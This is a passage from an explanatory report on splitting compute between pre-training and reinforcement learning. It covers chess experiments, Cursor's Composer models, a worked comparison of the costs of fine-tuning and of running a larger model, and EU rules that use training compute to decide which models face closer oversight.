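The level of 80 to 160 tokens per parameter may not apply to other models. Beam had far more tokens per parameter and still improved with reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pre-training on maths text. Versions with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and did better after the same amount of it. Qi and colleagues pre-trained on general web text, which may stop helping with maths sooner than maths text does.

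Shen and colleagues' main experiments used chess, where training many models takes little computing and every move is easy to check. The models learned from human games, then from examples of reasoning about possible moves, and finally through reinforcement learning, by trying to solve puzzles. For each total computing budget, the researchers looked for the best split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at low budgets to 32% at high ones. With little pre-training, the model was too weak to benefit much from practising on puzzles, but once it was strong enough, practice improved it more than training on further games did.

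That result is for a single attempt at each puzzle. When the larger models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning barely helped, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities more reliable.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and reaches a partly different conclusion. In the best split of the computing budget, pre-training gets the largest share, while the share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls. Neither study covers a language model close to full size, so the best split for one remains uncertain.

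Cursor put 85% of the compute into its own training, which seems to contradict both. But Moonshot had already pre-trained Kimi K2.5 and released it openly, so Cursor only had to decide how much training to add. We can therefore infer little from its 85% about what a company paying for all the training should do. Cursor also announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

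### Training cost and running cost

Fine-tuning a model takes computation once, whereas making it larger increases the computation needed for every query. The better choice therefore depends on how many queries the model will serve.

Suppose two open models can do a job equally well. One has 32 billion parameters and needs no further training. The other has 8 billion and needs reinforcement learning that takes 10²² operations. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 2,000-token reply takes 1.28 × 10¹⁴ operations with the larger model and 3.2 × 10¹³ with the smaller one. The table gives the total operations, including the tuning.

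| Queries served | 32 billion, no tuning | 8 billion, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 100 million | 1.28 × 10²² | 1.32 × 10²² |
| 10 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |

For a million queries, tuning and running the small model takes almost 80 times as much compute as running the large one. The two options use the same amount of compute at about 104 million queries. At 10 billion, the tuned model needs a quarter as much as the large one.

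The answer changes if the developer also has to pre-train the model. On a trillion tokens, pre-training the larger model would take 1.44 × 10²³ more operations than pre-training the smaller one. That is 14 times as many operations as the tuning takes, so the small model would use less computing in total from the first query.

The comparison also changes if tuning makes replies longer, as reinforcement learning on reasoning often does. If the small model used a quarter as many operations per token but needed 8,000 tokens to answer as well as the larger one does in 2,000, each reply would take the same number of operations with either model, and the developer would never recoup the computing used for tuning.

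Composer 2.5, a heavily tuned specialist, is cheap to use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost of $0.44 per programming task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting. Composer scored 63 on a set of coding tests, and Opus scored 67. The dollar figures are prices, not measurements of compute, and they also reflect profit margins and how many tokens each model writes. But for a company that runs millions of programming tasks, a roughly tenfold price difference could easily outweigh four points.

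### Rules that count training compute

Some regulations use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor's work on Composer 2 used about three times the base model's compute, far above that threshold. A modification the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which used 3.75% of its base model's compute, would fall far below it, even though such training can greatly improve a model's reasoning.

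Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that rules aimed at large training runs can miss improvements that need little computing power, which many more people can make. They recommended testing models for dangerous abilities with the best available techniques already added, and leaving a safety margin for techniques not yet invented.

Developers also need a consistent way to count the compute used in later training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models made by further training, follows the Commission's method of estimating compute from the hardware used. It lists 87,842 GPU-hours for the larger model and counts the processors that only scored replies during reinforcement learning. An earlier stage, meant to change the model's values, took just 210 GPU-hours. A compute threshold would almost never cover a stage that used so little, however much it altered the model's behaviour.
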